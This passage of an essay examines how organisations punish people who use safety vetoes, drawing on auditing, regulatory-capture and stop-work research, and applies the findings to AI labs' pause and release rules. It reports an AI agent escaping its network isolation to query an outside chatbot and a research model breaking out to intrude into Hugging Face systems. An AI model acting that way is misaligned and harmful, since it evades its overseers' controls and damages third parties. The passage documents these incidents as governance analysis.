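Prasad returned within two weeks at the FDA's request, according to Clinical Trials Arena (2026). On 6 March 2026 Makary announced that Prasad would leave again at the end of April and return to his professorship at the University of California, San Francisco. By then Prasad was in disputes with several drug companies, including one over a treatment for Huntington's disease, according to BMJ Group's *Vinay Prasad leaves FDA again amid dispute over Huntington's disease treatment*. Biotech shares rose on the news of his departure. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Vaccine Chief Vinay Prasad Set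 to Leave Post Next Month* (2026) adds that he had at times overruled his own scientific staff. The professorship probably made both departures much easier for him than they would have been for a career civil servant.

### Auditors who criticise their clients

A handful of cases can't show whether objecting harms people on average. The best data on a profession paid to object comes from company auditors. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who revealed a fraud often lost the client. Since 2004 the auditors of larger US companies have also had to publish an opinion on the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of its accounts. In an adverse opinion, the auditor tells investors that these controls have a serious weakness. This is milder than a veto, because the company can carry on, but it embarrasses the managers.

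*Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) examined whether audit offices that issue adverse opinions then lose business with their other clients. Their 2019 draft covers 2004 to 2016 and has 4,996 observations, each for one office with at least four clients in one year. Cowle and Rowe related the number of adverse opinions to the growth in the office's clients and fees over the following year, controlling for influences such as the office's size, errors in its clients' accounts, the year and the city.

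Companies that receive an adverse opinion often change auditors, which could reflect a quarrel with the auditor. Cowle and Rowe therefore excluded these departing clients from an office's starting count. Suppose an office has 20 clients, gives one an adverse opinion and loses it. Its starting count becomes 19. If it has 19 clients a year later, its growth is zero. If it has 18, it has also lost a client it never criticised, and its growth is −1/19, or about −5%. Any remaining effect comes from companies that only saw the auditor criticise another client.

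In the draft, each additional adverse opinion was associated with 2.2 percentage points less client growth and 6.1 points less fee growth. The published estimates are 2.8% for clients and 4.2% for fees, according to Colorado State University's *Auditors' leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests*. The average office had about 13 clients and lost 4.6% of them a year, while its fees grew by 5.4%. On the draft's figures, it would lose roughly one more client for every three or four adverse opinions, on top of any that left because they had received one. The effect was larger when the criticised company was large, and it shrank in the second year and was undetectable in the third. In the published paper, offices also recovered some of the lost growth when they issued fewer adverse opinions.

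Offices that issue many adverse opinions may differ from others in ways that also drive clients away. Cowle and Rowe got similar results when they compared each office with itself over time, so lasting differences between offices are an unlikely explanation. A change within an office, such as a good partner leaving, could still explain some of the lost business. The offices' remaining clients also became less risky on average, so some of the business they lost may have been work a careful auditor would rather not have.

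*What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?* (Bakke, Cowle and colleagues, 2025) found that audit firms were more likely to reassign partners who had issued an adverse opinion, and gave them less prestigious clients who paid lower fees. *Study Finds Negative Impact on Audit Partners who Give Adverse Internal Control* (Ho) reports that, in a 2023 draft of the study, the total fees from these partners' clients grew by 14.7% less, or about $480,000 for an average partner. Those fees go to the firm, so the partner's own loss is presumably much smaller.

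The damage to partners' portfolios lasted at least three years, longer than the effect on offices. Partners who took over a client and repeated a predecessor's adverse opinion did not suffer this damage. Their clients also had weak controls, which suggests that firms react to the person who first objects. Bakke and Rowe (2026), in *When Reporting Internal Control Problems Costs Audit Partners*, advise firms to protect partners whose adverse opinions are warranted.

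### Who gets proved right

Kelsey was vindicated because thalidomide was already on sale in Europe, where people could eventually see what approval would have done. Few vetoes come with such a comparison. McDonald, Boisjoly and Moore were vindicated because their objections failed. Had NASA waited for warmer weather, the shuttle might well have flown safely, and Boisjoly would have been the engineer who delayed a launch over a danger he admitted he could not quantify.

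What people lost tracked who controlled their jobs more closely than whether they were right. Boisjoly was as right as McDonald and still lost his career at Thiokol. Thiokol and HBOS employed the people who objected, while Richardson-Merrell could annoy Kelsey but not dismiss her. Sarepta did not employ Prasad either, but he held a senior post in a political administration where his critics had influence.

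Famous cases over-represent people who turned out to be right, since mistaken refusals rarely come to light. Anyone who learns about vetoes from the Kelsey and Challenger cases may conclude that someone attacked for using a veto is probably right, but these cases can't show that.

Even Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide could have been a harmful mistake. Richardson-Merrell argued that people could not kill themselves with the drug as they could with barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, and she saw some truth in this. If thalidomide had been safe, keeping it off the market might have led to deaths that probably nobody would have counted. Her decision would have been just as reasonable on the evidence available in 1961.

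Much less is known about what happens to people whose vetoes were mistaken. The closest case is the pause on Elevidys for patients who could walk, but lifting a pause after new information doesn't show that imposing it was wrong. The auditing studies don't separate justified adverse opinions from unjustified ones. In the 2023 draft that Ho describes, partners suffered most when their opinions were likely to be more subjective. Firms may have been punishing poor judgement, or it may be easier to blame a person for a judgement than for a measurement. Either way, people whose vetoes rest on judgement seem to take the greater personal risk. Protecting them only if they turn out to be right would help them little, because nobody knows whether a refusal is correct when it is made.

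## How the prospect of punishment changes decisions

People know about Frances Kelsey, Allan McDonald and Paul Moore because they objected. When a reviewer signs because they fear being punished for objecting, nobody fires or sues them, and the file shows an ordinary approval. So a company with no record of retaliation may treat its veto-holders well, or they may have given in before anyone had a reason to punish them.

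Threats can change the decisions of many more people than are actually punished. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, demanded that 463 mayors resign and threatened them with kidnapping and assassination. Two months later, two mayors were dead and 222 had resigned. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) uses this case to illustrate a mathematical model of how interest groups influence officials. The title means "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that drug cartels gave Colombian judges.

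The model also covers smear campaigns and lawsuits, which are closer to what most veto-holders have to fear. Such threats date back at least to 1776, when Adam Smith, quoted by Dal Bó and colleagues, wrote that a member of parliament who opposed monopolists could expect abuse and insults, and more so if he had "authority enough to be able to thwart them".

### A model of bribes and threats

In the model, a group wants a favour from an official. It offers a bribe *b* if the official yields and threatens a punishment *p* if the official refuses. For a safety veto, the favour is a signature and the group is whoever needs it, such as a delegated engineer's employer. The bribe could be a promotion or a good next job instead of cash.

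Yielding also costs the official something, *c*, such as a bad conscience or the risk of getting caught. This is the *m* of the earlier rule, *m* + *g* > *qL*. An official who yields ends up with *b* − *c*, and one who refuses ends up with −*p*. The official therefore yields when

*b* + *p* ≥ *c*

A threat of 4 thus has the same effect as a bribe of 4. The condition is the earlier rule in different notation, where *p* is the expected loss *qL* and the bribe an official gives up by refusing counts as a negative *g*.

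For the group, however, bribes and threats differ because it pays a bribe only if the official yields and pays for a punishment only if the official refuses. Some officials will refuse whatever the offer, because they are too honest or because somebody is watching them, and the group can't tell in advance which ones will.

Suppose that a bribe of size *b* costs the group β*b*²/2 and a punishment of size *p* costs it ρ*p*²/2, so each extra unit of either costs more than the one before. β and ρ measure how hard it is to bribe and to punish, which depends on factors such as auditors and courts. The numbers that follow are invented. Let β be 1 and *c* be 10, and let half of all officials be able to accept a bribe.

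If the group can only bribe, it has to offer 10, which costs it 50. It makes the offer only if the favour is worth at least 50.

If the group can also threaten, it needs a bribe *b* and a threat *p* that add up to 10. Half of the officials yield and half refuse, so the group is as likely to pay for the bribe as for the punishment. It breaks even when the favour is worth *b*²/2 + ρ*p*²/2. To minimise that sum, the group raises the threat until another unit of threat would cost as much as the unit of bribe it replaces, which happens when *b* = ρ*p*. Since *b* and *p* add up to 10, the threat is 10/(1 + ρ).

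| Cost of punishing (ρ) | Threat *p* | Bribe *b* | Smallest favour worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group cannot threaten | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

When punishment is cheap (ρ = 0.25), pressuring the official is worthwhile even for a favour worth 10, and the official gets a bribe of only 2 for something that costs them 10.

Increasing what a punisher loses by punishing officials protects their decisions as well as the officials themselves. Suppose a signature is worth 30 to a company. At ρ = 1 the company applies pressure, and half of the officials give way. If a new law makes the company lose four times as much by punishing them, the threshold rises to 40 and the company leaves all of them alone, without any official having to invoke the law. Inside a company ρ is probably low unless someone raises it, because a manager loses almost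 nothing by giving someone a dull assignment or a poor appraisal.

However, the threshold never rises above 50, no matter how expensive punishment becomes, because the group can use bribes instead. A company that would gain far more than 50 from a signature will still try to get it, so rewards for yielding need controls too. If bribes and punishments both cost four times as much (β = ρ = 4), the threshold is 100.

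The same formulas show why a count of punishments is hard to interpret. If β = ρ = 1 again, but nine in ten officials in an office can accept rather than half, the group threatens 9 and offers only 1, because it will rarely have to carry out the threat. Nine in ten officials yield, and one in ten suffers a harsh punishment. If only one in ten can accept in a second office, the group threatens 1 and offers 9, and nine in ten refuse and suffer a mild punishment. An inspector who counted punishments would find nine times as many in the second office, although its officials refuse nine times as often. The inspector would also have to count refusals to tell the two apart.

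### Threats that nobody carries out

*Plata o Plomo?* assumes that officials believe the threat. This is a strong assumption, because punishing an official who has already refused uses the group's resources and doesn't reverse the decision. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why a group might punish anyway. In its example, an industry lobby needs permits from officials in different regions, one after another, and each official can see how the lobby treated the earlier ones. The lobby may be the type that always punishes. Even a lobby that would rather not punish gains from looking like that type, because later officials then yield for less.

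In one worked case with ten officials, yielding costs each official 3, and punishing an official would cost that official 1.3 and the lobby 1. All ten yield, and the lobby never punishes anyone. The first six accept 1.7 instead of 3 because the lobby would certainly punish a refusal so early in the series. Later officials get more because the lobby has less future business in which its reputation matters.

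A manufacturer that repeatedly brings products to the same regulator is in a similar position to this lobby, and so is an employer whose hundreds of engineers can see what happens to one of them. A start-up with a single product has less to gain from a reputation for revenge. Visible punishments can still have a lasting effect. Korbak and colleagues described fear among their former colleagues at OpenAI after the dismissals, which fits this pattern, whatever the company intended.

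Dal Bó and Di Tella had earlier studied threats without bribes in *Capture by Threat* (2003). In that setting, even honest and able leaders may choose bad policies, because taking no money does not protect them from harassment. Dal Bó and Di Tella suggest that voters might reasonably ignore press reports about a politician's private life, because doing so makes smears less useful. In an interview with ProMarket, an economics publication, Di Tella recalled good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation. He said reformers' own parties often left them to face attacks alone. This is one economist's recollection, but bribery investigations would miss the problem he describes.

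### Who still wants the post

Threats also affect who applies for a post. In *Plata o Plomo?*, an official who faces an active group loses *p* whether they refuse and are punished or yield and take a bribe that is *p* less than *c*. When a group can only bribe, the bribe just covers *c*, so the post is still worth its salary.

If the salary is 100 and the threat lowers the value of the post by 8, anyone who could earn more than 92 elsewhere stays away. The government could raise the salary, but at any given salary the threat still puts off the ablest candidates. Cheaper bribes can have the same effect, because more groups then find it worthwhile to apply pressure, and each of them also uses threats. Dal Bó and colleagues add that giving officials more to decide can lower their quality, because a larger prize attracts pressure that a smaller one would not. This is a concern for anyone who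 plans to give one person a large veto.

The argument treats ability as the salary a person could earn elsewhere and assumes that a punishment hurts everyone equally. The equal-harm assumption is doubtful for dismissal, because an able engineer with two job offers loses less by being fired than a mediocre one with none. Threats of dismissal could therefore deter mediocre candidates more. Threats to reputation probably deter able candidates more, since people with a good name have more to lose.

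Some anecdotal evidence supports the effect on recruitment. In 2002 Mario Blejer, the new president of Argentina's central bank, asked for legal immunity for its leadership, partly because the bank had trouble attracting distinguished professionals, and he resigned after Congress refused. In the model, immunity reduces corruption only where the courts work badly.

### Utility commissioners who avoid criticism

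A company can influence an official without lying about them or breaking any law. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, studied the US state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a company's costs fall, the commission can open a rate review to lower prices. Like a safety veto, a review requires an official to impose a loss on a company that can complain.

Leaver's commissioners take no bribes and want to decide well, but they also care what future employers and professional peers think of them. The company knows its own costs, so it can tell when the commission has made a mistake. It complains in public ("squawks") if the commission was wrongly tough and keeps quiet if the commission was wrongly generous.

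Suppose half of all commissioners are able and judge costs correctly 90% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. These figures are invented to illustrate Leaver's reasoning. If everyone follows their own judgement, an observer who sees a tough decision proved right should put the chance that the commissioner is able at 60%. If the company exposes the decision as a mistake, the chance drops to 20%. Nobody examines generous decisions, so after one of those the chance stays at 50%. A weaker commissioner who is tough can expect an average of 44% (0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%), which is worse than the 50% from being generous. An able one can expect 56% and so gains from being tough.

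Less able commissioners are generous too often, and more so when reputation matters more to them. They are not generous every time, because then any tough decision would mark its maker as able, and less able commissioners would want to make tough decisions too.

Term length gave Leaver a way to test this. Commissioners with short terms will soon need another job, so they should care more about their reputation and hold fewer reviews. The usual theory of regulatory capture, in which companies buy favours, implies the opposite, because a long term gives a company and a commissioner time to build trust. This is one reason governments often shorten terms after a scandal.

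Leaver compared 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Companies were about 6 percentage points more likely to face a review where regulators served six-year terms rather than five-year ones. The difference was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. In the five states that changed their terms, mostly by shortening them, the share of companies facing a new review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990, compared with a fall from 57% to 25% in states that kept long terms. The difference between these declines is only weakly significant on its own, but the regressions, which control for many other factors, also link shorter terms to fewer reviews.

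Companies can also ask for reviews, usually to raise prices, and the records often do not show who asked. Leaver therefore looked at prices as well, and found that household electricity was about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper when terms were a year longer. She puts the saving at about 20 dollars per household a year. That assumes annual use of about 30,800 kilowatt-hours, roughly three times what an American home typically uses, so the saving was probably nearer 7 dollars. The direction of the effect matters more here than its size. The published version, Leaver (2009), also reports more reviews and lower bills with longer terms.

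Leaver reads these results as evidence against ordinary capture, which predicts fewer reviews under long terms, a pattern she did not find. The evidence for her own theory is weaker, because commissioners with longer terms may simply learn more about the job. She points out that reviews fell abruptly after states shortened terms, before anyone could have lost experience, but learning could still explain part of the pattern.

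Fear of criticism and favours can operate together. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* stresses that a bribe in Leaver's capture model could be any perk or future favour, not just cash. Leaver accepts that both motives may be present and that companies may simply have found that criticism works better. If so, very long terms could make favours worthwhile again, and she declines to recommend jobs for life. For a safety veto, the result is a reason to be wary of short appointments for mid-career people, who will soon be asking the industry or their peers for work.

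### The next job

The most common favour is probably a job in the regulated industry. A company can legally offer one, and it can also decline to hire someone who was strict without doing anything that could be recorded as retaliation. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue that a company may prefer jobs to hidden payments because everybody can see the jobs. Each lenient regulator it hires shows current regulators that it rewards leniency.

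The clearest evidence that such prospects matter comes from studying patent examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million US patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave for law firms that file patents for clients, often for much higher pay. The cover sheet of each letter shows the examiner's name and the law firm's address, so each side knows who the other is.

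Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Their grant rates were also 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same postal area as their future employer, which might have hired them but didn't. This suggests that examiners weren't simply joining firms whose work they already admired. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents granted to future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this requires an explicit deal.

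The prospect of a job at a private law firm may make lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher at the SEC. Damages were 28% higher, and charges against the chief executive more likely, in cases handled by lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile on this measure than in cases handled by those who joined a middling firm. A law firm that wants expertise has reason to hire a lawyer who has shown it in court. Some results suggested leniency, for example among lawyers who joined firms with many former SEC staff, but not for every outcome.

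The study covers only cases that the SEC chose to bring. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do more by never filing the case, which deHaan and colleagues could not observe. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, considers the study's limitations too great for meaningful conclusions. That seems a little harsh, since the study does at least make general leniency in court unlikely. But the important decision for a veto-holder is whether to act at all, which the study does not test.

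*Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies a rule that bars senior US federal staff above a certain salary from contacting their former agency on its business for a year after they leave. In 33 agencies, salaries bunch just below the threshold, and employees who stay below it give up about $6,400. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and bunching appeared there only from 2014. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who had lost some of their outside job options, then increased their enforcement activity. This is hard to explain unless the hope of an outside job had been holding some of them back.

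The SEC findings are compatible if lawyers start fewer cases when they hope for an industry job but fight hard in those they start. The evidence doesn't establish this, and the studies cover different years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that findings vary by setting, and Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier studies of bank examiners tended to find no capture.

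How a safety veto affects a person's job prospects probably depends a great deal on what the next employer wants. A company that needs someone to find faults before the regulator does might value a reputation for refusing, but one that wants a quick approval would not.

Banning such jobs makes government posts less attractive to people who take them partly for what they can earn afterwards. In simulations by Kalmenovitz and colleagues, extending the one-year restriction to two years reduced leniency by only 0.5%. Doubling the chance that lenient regulators are caught and reprimanded halved leniency, but also reduced the number of people willing to work for the government by 4.1%.

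### When refusing is the safe choice

Punishing lenient regulators can also lead veto holders to refuse things that are safe, because refusing protects them from that punishment. In Leaver's model, the bias shifts from leniency to toughness if critics expose only wrongly generous decisions, and weaker commissioners then make tough decisions to avoid exposure. An electricity company has no reason to complain that its regulator was too generous, but newspapers and legislators do.

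A small calculation, again with invented figures, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a reviewer would receive 90 units of blame for approving a harmful drug and 10 for refusing a good one. If the chance that the drug is harmful is *x*, the reviewer's expected blame is 90*x* for approving and 10(1 − *x*) for refusing. The reviewer refuses whenever *x* is above 10%, even if a wrong refusal would kill as many patients as a wrong approval. If nobody blames the reviewer for refusing, the reviewer refuses whenever there is any chance that the drug is harmful.

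Critics of the FDA have made this argument since the early 1970s. In 1962, after the thalidomide affair, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the flow of new drugs had since fallen by more than half, and that this had harmed patients more than keeping out useless drugs had helped them. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell found that a number of valuable drugs had reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, and called the delay a drug lag. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

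Defenders of the FDA replied that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962 and also fell in Britain, so the law could explain only part of the decline. Delay also protects patients when other countries discover a drug's dangers first, as they did with thalidomide. Part of the lag may have come from a shortage of staff rather than fear. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Reviews became much faster, and by the 2000s the FDA often approved new drugs before its European counterpart.

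The deadlines may have pushed some reviewers to approve drugs too quickly. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. Delays can also provoke public opposition. AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to drugs, and Vinay Prasad faced a hostile campaign after he tried to stop shipments of a gene therapy in 2025. Schmidt's complaint therefore describes the pressure on reviewers in the 1970s better than the pressure on them now, at least for diseases with organised patients.

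A higher bar for approval than for refusal is still reasonable when an approval could cause irreversible harm, but not when reviewers set the bar according to their own personal risk. Leaver proposes exposing both kinds of mistake, so that neither decision shields a weaker official from criticism. She suggests subsidising consumer groups so that someone complains when a regulator is too generous, and having independent auditors publicise good decisions as well as bad ones. For a safety veto, auditors would have to examine refusals too. They will often be unable to tell whether a refused product was safe, although evidence from another country that approved it can sometimes settle the question. They can still check whether the reviewer's reasons matched the evidence at the time.

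## Writing the rules so that a refusal is routine

People punish a veto-holder when they can see the refusal and connect it to a person. An organisation can change how visible a refusal is by wording the veto power differently, before it pays for lawyers or guarantees anyone a job. The wording determines what happens if the holder does nothing, whether a fixed threshold or someone's judgement triggers a stop, who can override a stop, and how often stops occur.

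### If the holder does nothing

Under the sixty-day rule that applied to thalidomide, a reviewer's silence counted as approval, so Frances Kelsey had to object under her own name. Under the opposite rule, a project can't proceed until someone signs. A reviewer with doubts can wait to sign, which is less provocative than a formal objection.

The default also changes *m*, the cost of approving. In the earlier example, *m* was 50,000 dollars and the loss from punishment was 100,000, so the holder refused if the chance of punishment was below 50%. If silence counts as approval, there is no signature to trace to the holder after an accident, so *m* might be only 20,000 dollars (an invented figure, like the others). The holder then refuses only if the chance of punishment is below 20%.

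Stopping projects by default also causes problems. If a reviewer has time for 60 files a year and receives 100, a rule that stops unreviewed projects will hold up 40 of them and anger their managers, while a rule that lets them proceed will let those 40 go ahead unread. Under the stopping rule, the reviewer may well end up signing files without reading much of them. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes something similar at a water company. Repair crews had to inspect their vehicles before each shift, and if any check failed they had to fix the fault or get special permission to drive. One operator estimated that thorough inspections could take a two-person crew two hours. Crews expected supervisors to comment on the lost time, so they checked some items only superficially.

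OpenAI has made stopping the default for some of its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that a monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when a model has probably violated a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. An engineer who pauses a run at that point is following procedure, whereas letting it continue would require an explanation.

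An incident a month later suggests such a rule may not be enough. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in training found a gap in its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If the alert fell under the August rule, they should have paused about two hours sooner. OpenAI now halts the work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet, so employees no longer have to make that decision.

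### Thresholds agreed in advance

Thiokol's engineers proposed their 53-degree limit the night before the Challenger launch, so NASA could object that they were inventing a new rule. If both organisations had agreed on the limit a year earlier, a cold forecast would have delayed the launch as a matter of routine. The engineers would still have had to defend the number, but at a time when nobody was waiting to launch.

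*We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) used focus groups to study stop-work decisions. According to a summary of the study by Havinga and colleagues, specific procedures and stop-work policies helped because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping. A worker who cites a rule doesn't have to convince anyone of how dangerous the job is.

Many AI companies have adopted thresholds of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting a model's development or release among the features their policies share. A company commits to stop if a model acquires a specified dangerous ability before adequate safeguards are in place. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 such policies on 65 criteria, with a median score of 18%, and found many commitments too vague to predict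 what a company would do. If applying a rule depends on the safety lead's judgment, they can't attribute a refusal to the rule alone.

A project team can game a precise threshold by repeating the test until the product passes. If the product is exactly at the limit, so that each test has an even chance of passing it, the team has a 97% chance of getting a pass within five attempts. The rule therefore has to set the number of tests as well as the limit, and someone other than the project team should run them.

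Thresholds can also miss unexpected dangers. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that it had focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and on models its own staff were using, which it had considered the riskiest work, but the evaluation fell into neither category.

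OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines thresholds with judgement. Test scores set in advance indicate that a model may have reached a new level of risk, and the company then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out. This puts the burden of proof on the case for the product, whereas NASA's staff had put it on the engineers. The thresholds are still exploratory for some dangers, including manipulation of the public and most forms of losing control of a model. A person who objects on those grounds has to rely mainly on judgement, and studies of auditors suggest that objectors suffer most in that situation.

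Judgement can also undo the protection a threshold gives if people can use it to explain away a bad result. A safer wording would let judgement add a stop but never cancel one. Anyone who wanted to go ahead after a failed test would then need an override.

### Overrides in writing

A veto that nobody can override may be the most dangerous kind to hold. Some refusals will be mistaken, and if changing the holder's mind is the only way to continue, everyone who wants the project will pressure the holder. An override lets them appeal to someone else instead.

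Managers don't need a formal override if they can persuade the veto holder to agree, as happened with Thiokol's head of engineering before the Challenger launch. The holder then signs, and is responsible if there is an accident.

A written override leaves the refusal on file. A named executive signs a statement saying that they have read the objection, explaining why they are going ahead anyway, and accepting responsibility for the result. The refusal then delays the project by a day or so instead of a month, which gives people less reason to be angry with the veto holder. The executive, instead of the holder, has to worry about their signature turning up in an accident investigation, and may decide that the launch date isn't worth the risk. The rule should also stop managers from asking the holder to withdraw a refusal unless they have new evidence, since otherwise they will try that first.

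Frequent overrides discourage refusals, and a record of many overrides can make a careful reviewer seem to have poor judgement. It would be better to count overrides by the executive who signed them and report the count to the board.

OpenAI documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. A safety lead can later point to those conditions, but the provision does not expressly require executives to respond to advice they have rejected. Warnings from people without a veto are even easier to dismiss. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

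### Small stops and large ones

Suppose a reviewer examines a product once, at the end of a year's work, and finds a fault that takes 60 days to correct because so much else depends on the faulty part. With monthly reviews, the same fault might have taken only five days to correct. A manager whose schedule allows for a week's delay would then have little reason to retaliate against the reviewer.

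Frequent refusals also make each one less remarkable. In a department where everybody refuses something now and then, a manager can infer little about a person from one refusal. This doesn't help a reviewer who refuses far more often than colleagues do, so it works best when the whole department refuses things regularly.

Toyota's car plants have a version of this. An assembly worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, which calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until a fixed point, where it stops unless the leader has dealt with the problem. Pulling the cord is mainly a request for help, and the leader decides whether the line can keep running. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works in much the same way, except that software raises the alert. The comparison has limits, because a team leader can see a badly fitted door at once, but nobody could have settled even within a month whether thalidomide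 harmed a foetus.

### Why workers seldom use stop-work authority

Stop-work authority does badly on the first two choices, because work continues unless somebody objects, and the objection often rests on the worker's own judgement. SHRM, the US association of human resources professionals, lists reasons workers give for not stopping work, such as being new to the job or the crew, intimidation, and colleagues who insist they have always done it this way.

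Weber and colleagues found similar results in their focus groups. Workers worried about how others would respond, whether anyone would find them credible, and whether people would agree about the risk. Experience and job security also mattered, and support from managers and the team made stopping work easier. Weber and colleagues concluded that stopping work depends on more than a worker's willingness, and that the authority to do so needs a supportive environment.

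Companies often ask workers to sign a pledge that they will stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues point out that this creates a duty to stop and a way to hold workers accountable after an accident. In the formula, a pledge raises *m* but leaves the punishment for stopping unchanged, so it may produce a few more stops. Assertiveness training also has a mixed record. It can make people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but the wider aviation-style training programmes that include it have not been found to improve safety.

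Havinga and colleagues watched people at work rather than using focus groups, which rely on what people remember and are willing to tell. The lead researcher spent three months at the water company, rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, and interviewed supervisors and safety staff. The researchers counted a stop whenever a crew considered or decided not to finish a job as originally assigned, whatever the reason.

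By that definition, crews stopped often. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, and more than half of the days observed included at least one stop. A crew called the scheduling office, explained what the job needed and moved on, without having to convince anyone. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not suffered for it. New operators learned when to hand over a job as part of learning the trade.

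The formal safety rules had much less influence. All but one of the crews said at least one of that day's checklists contained an impossible item. Some crews ticked the impossible items, some left them blank and some put a cross, but they all did the work in much the same way. Stopping would have achieved nothing, because the next crew would have faced the same rule with the same tools. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. A job turned out to lie inside a rail corridor, and the operator asked for a railway observer without opening the checklist. This time stopping made the job safer, because the company could send an observer.

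Most of these stops were easy, which limits what they show about a safety veto. Crews typically stopped because another crew had better equipment or the shift was about to end. When a job was urgent and no replacement was available, they carried on, and they felt more pressure to continue if customers had no water. Crews at the most remote depot, who more often heard what became of the jobs they had handed over, talked most about the burden on colleagues. The researcher chose the topic partly because stops seemed so common at this company, so other companies may have far fewer.

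Still, the study suggests that people stop work when they can see how stopping will lead to the job getting done properly, and that this explains unused stop-work authority better than timidity does. Havinga and colleagues therefore recommend giving crews an alternative, such as a specialised team that can take over. A reviewer can similarly state what would make a project acceptable, much as Kelsey did when she listed the gaps in the thalidomide application.

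A serious drawback of treating a refusal as ordinary scheduling is that the organisation can learn less about why the work stopped. The water crews told the office what the next crew would need but said less about what had gone wrong, and the impossible items stayed on the checklists. An organisation that wants to make stopping easy and still learn from each stop could have someone other than the veto holder's manager ask for the reason later.

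### Who decides at OpenAI and in the Senate draft

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may examine these decisions, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

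Halting a model in research has become technically easy. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system itself fails. It works even when researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. The two and a half hours in September show that the slow part is deciding. A switch can't speed that up unless the decision is automatic too.

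| Decision | Who decides | If they stay silent | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing research after a top-priority alert | The safety, security and research teams | The teams should pause after 30 minutes | The August rules name nobody |
| Releasing a model | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The model stays unreleased | The board's committee, with the full board, can delay a release |
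| Delaying a release that leadership wants | The Safety and Security Committee, with the full board | The release goes ahead | Unclear if the two disagree |
| Blocking a model under the Senate draft | The US government | Probably, the release goes ahead | A federal court |

The August rules name three teams that can order the pause, but a cautious designer would want a person on duty to have that role. Each team can assume that another will order the pause, although the 30-minute limit reduces that danger. The rules also do not specify who may restart the work.

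The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves release decisions to the company's executives. An advisory group recommends safeguards, and leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group therefore has no safety veto, and executives who reject its advice aren't overriding anyone. A model isn't released without approval, which is a good default, but the people who approve it are also responsible for the company's revenue.

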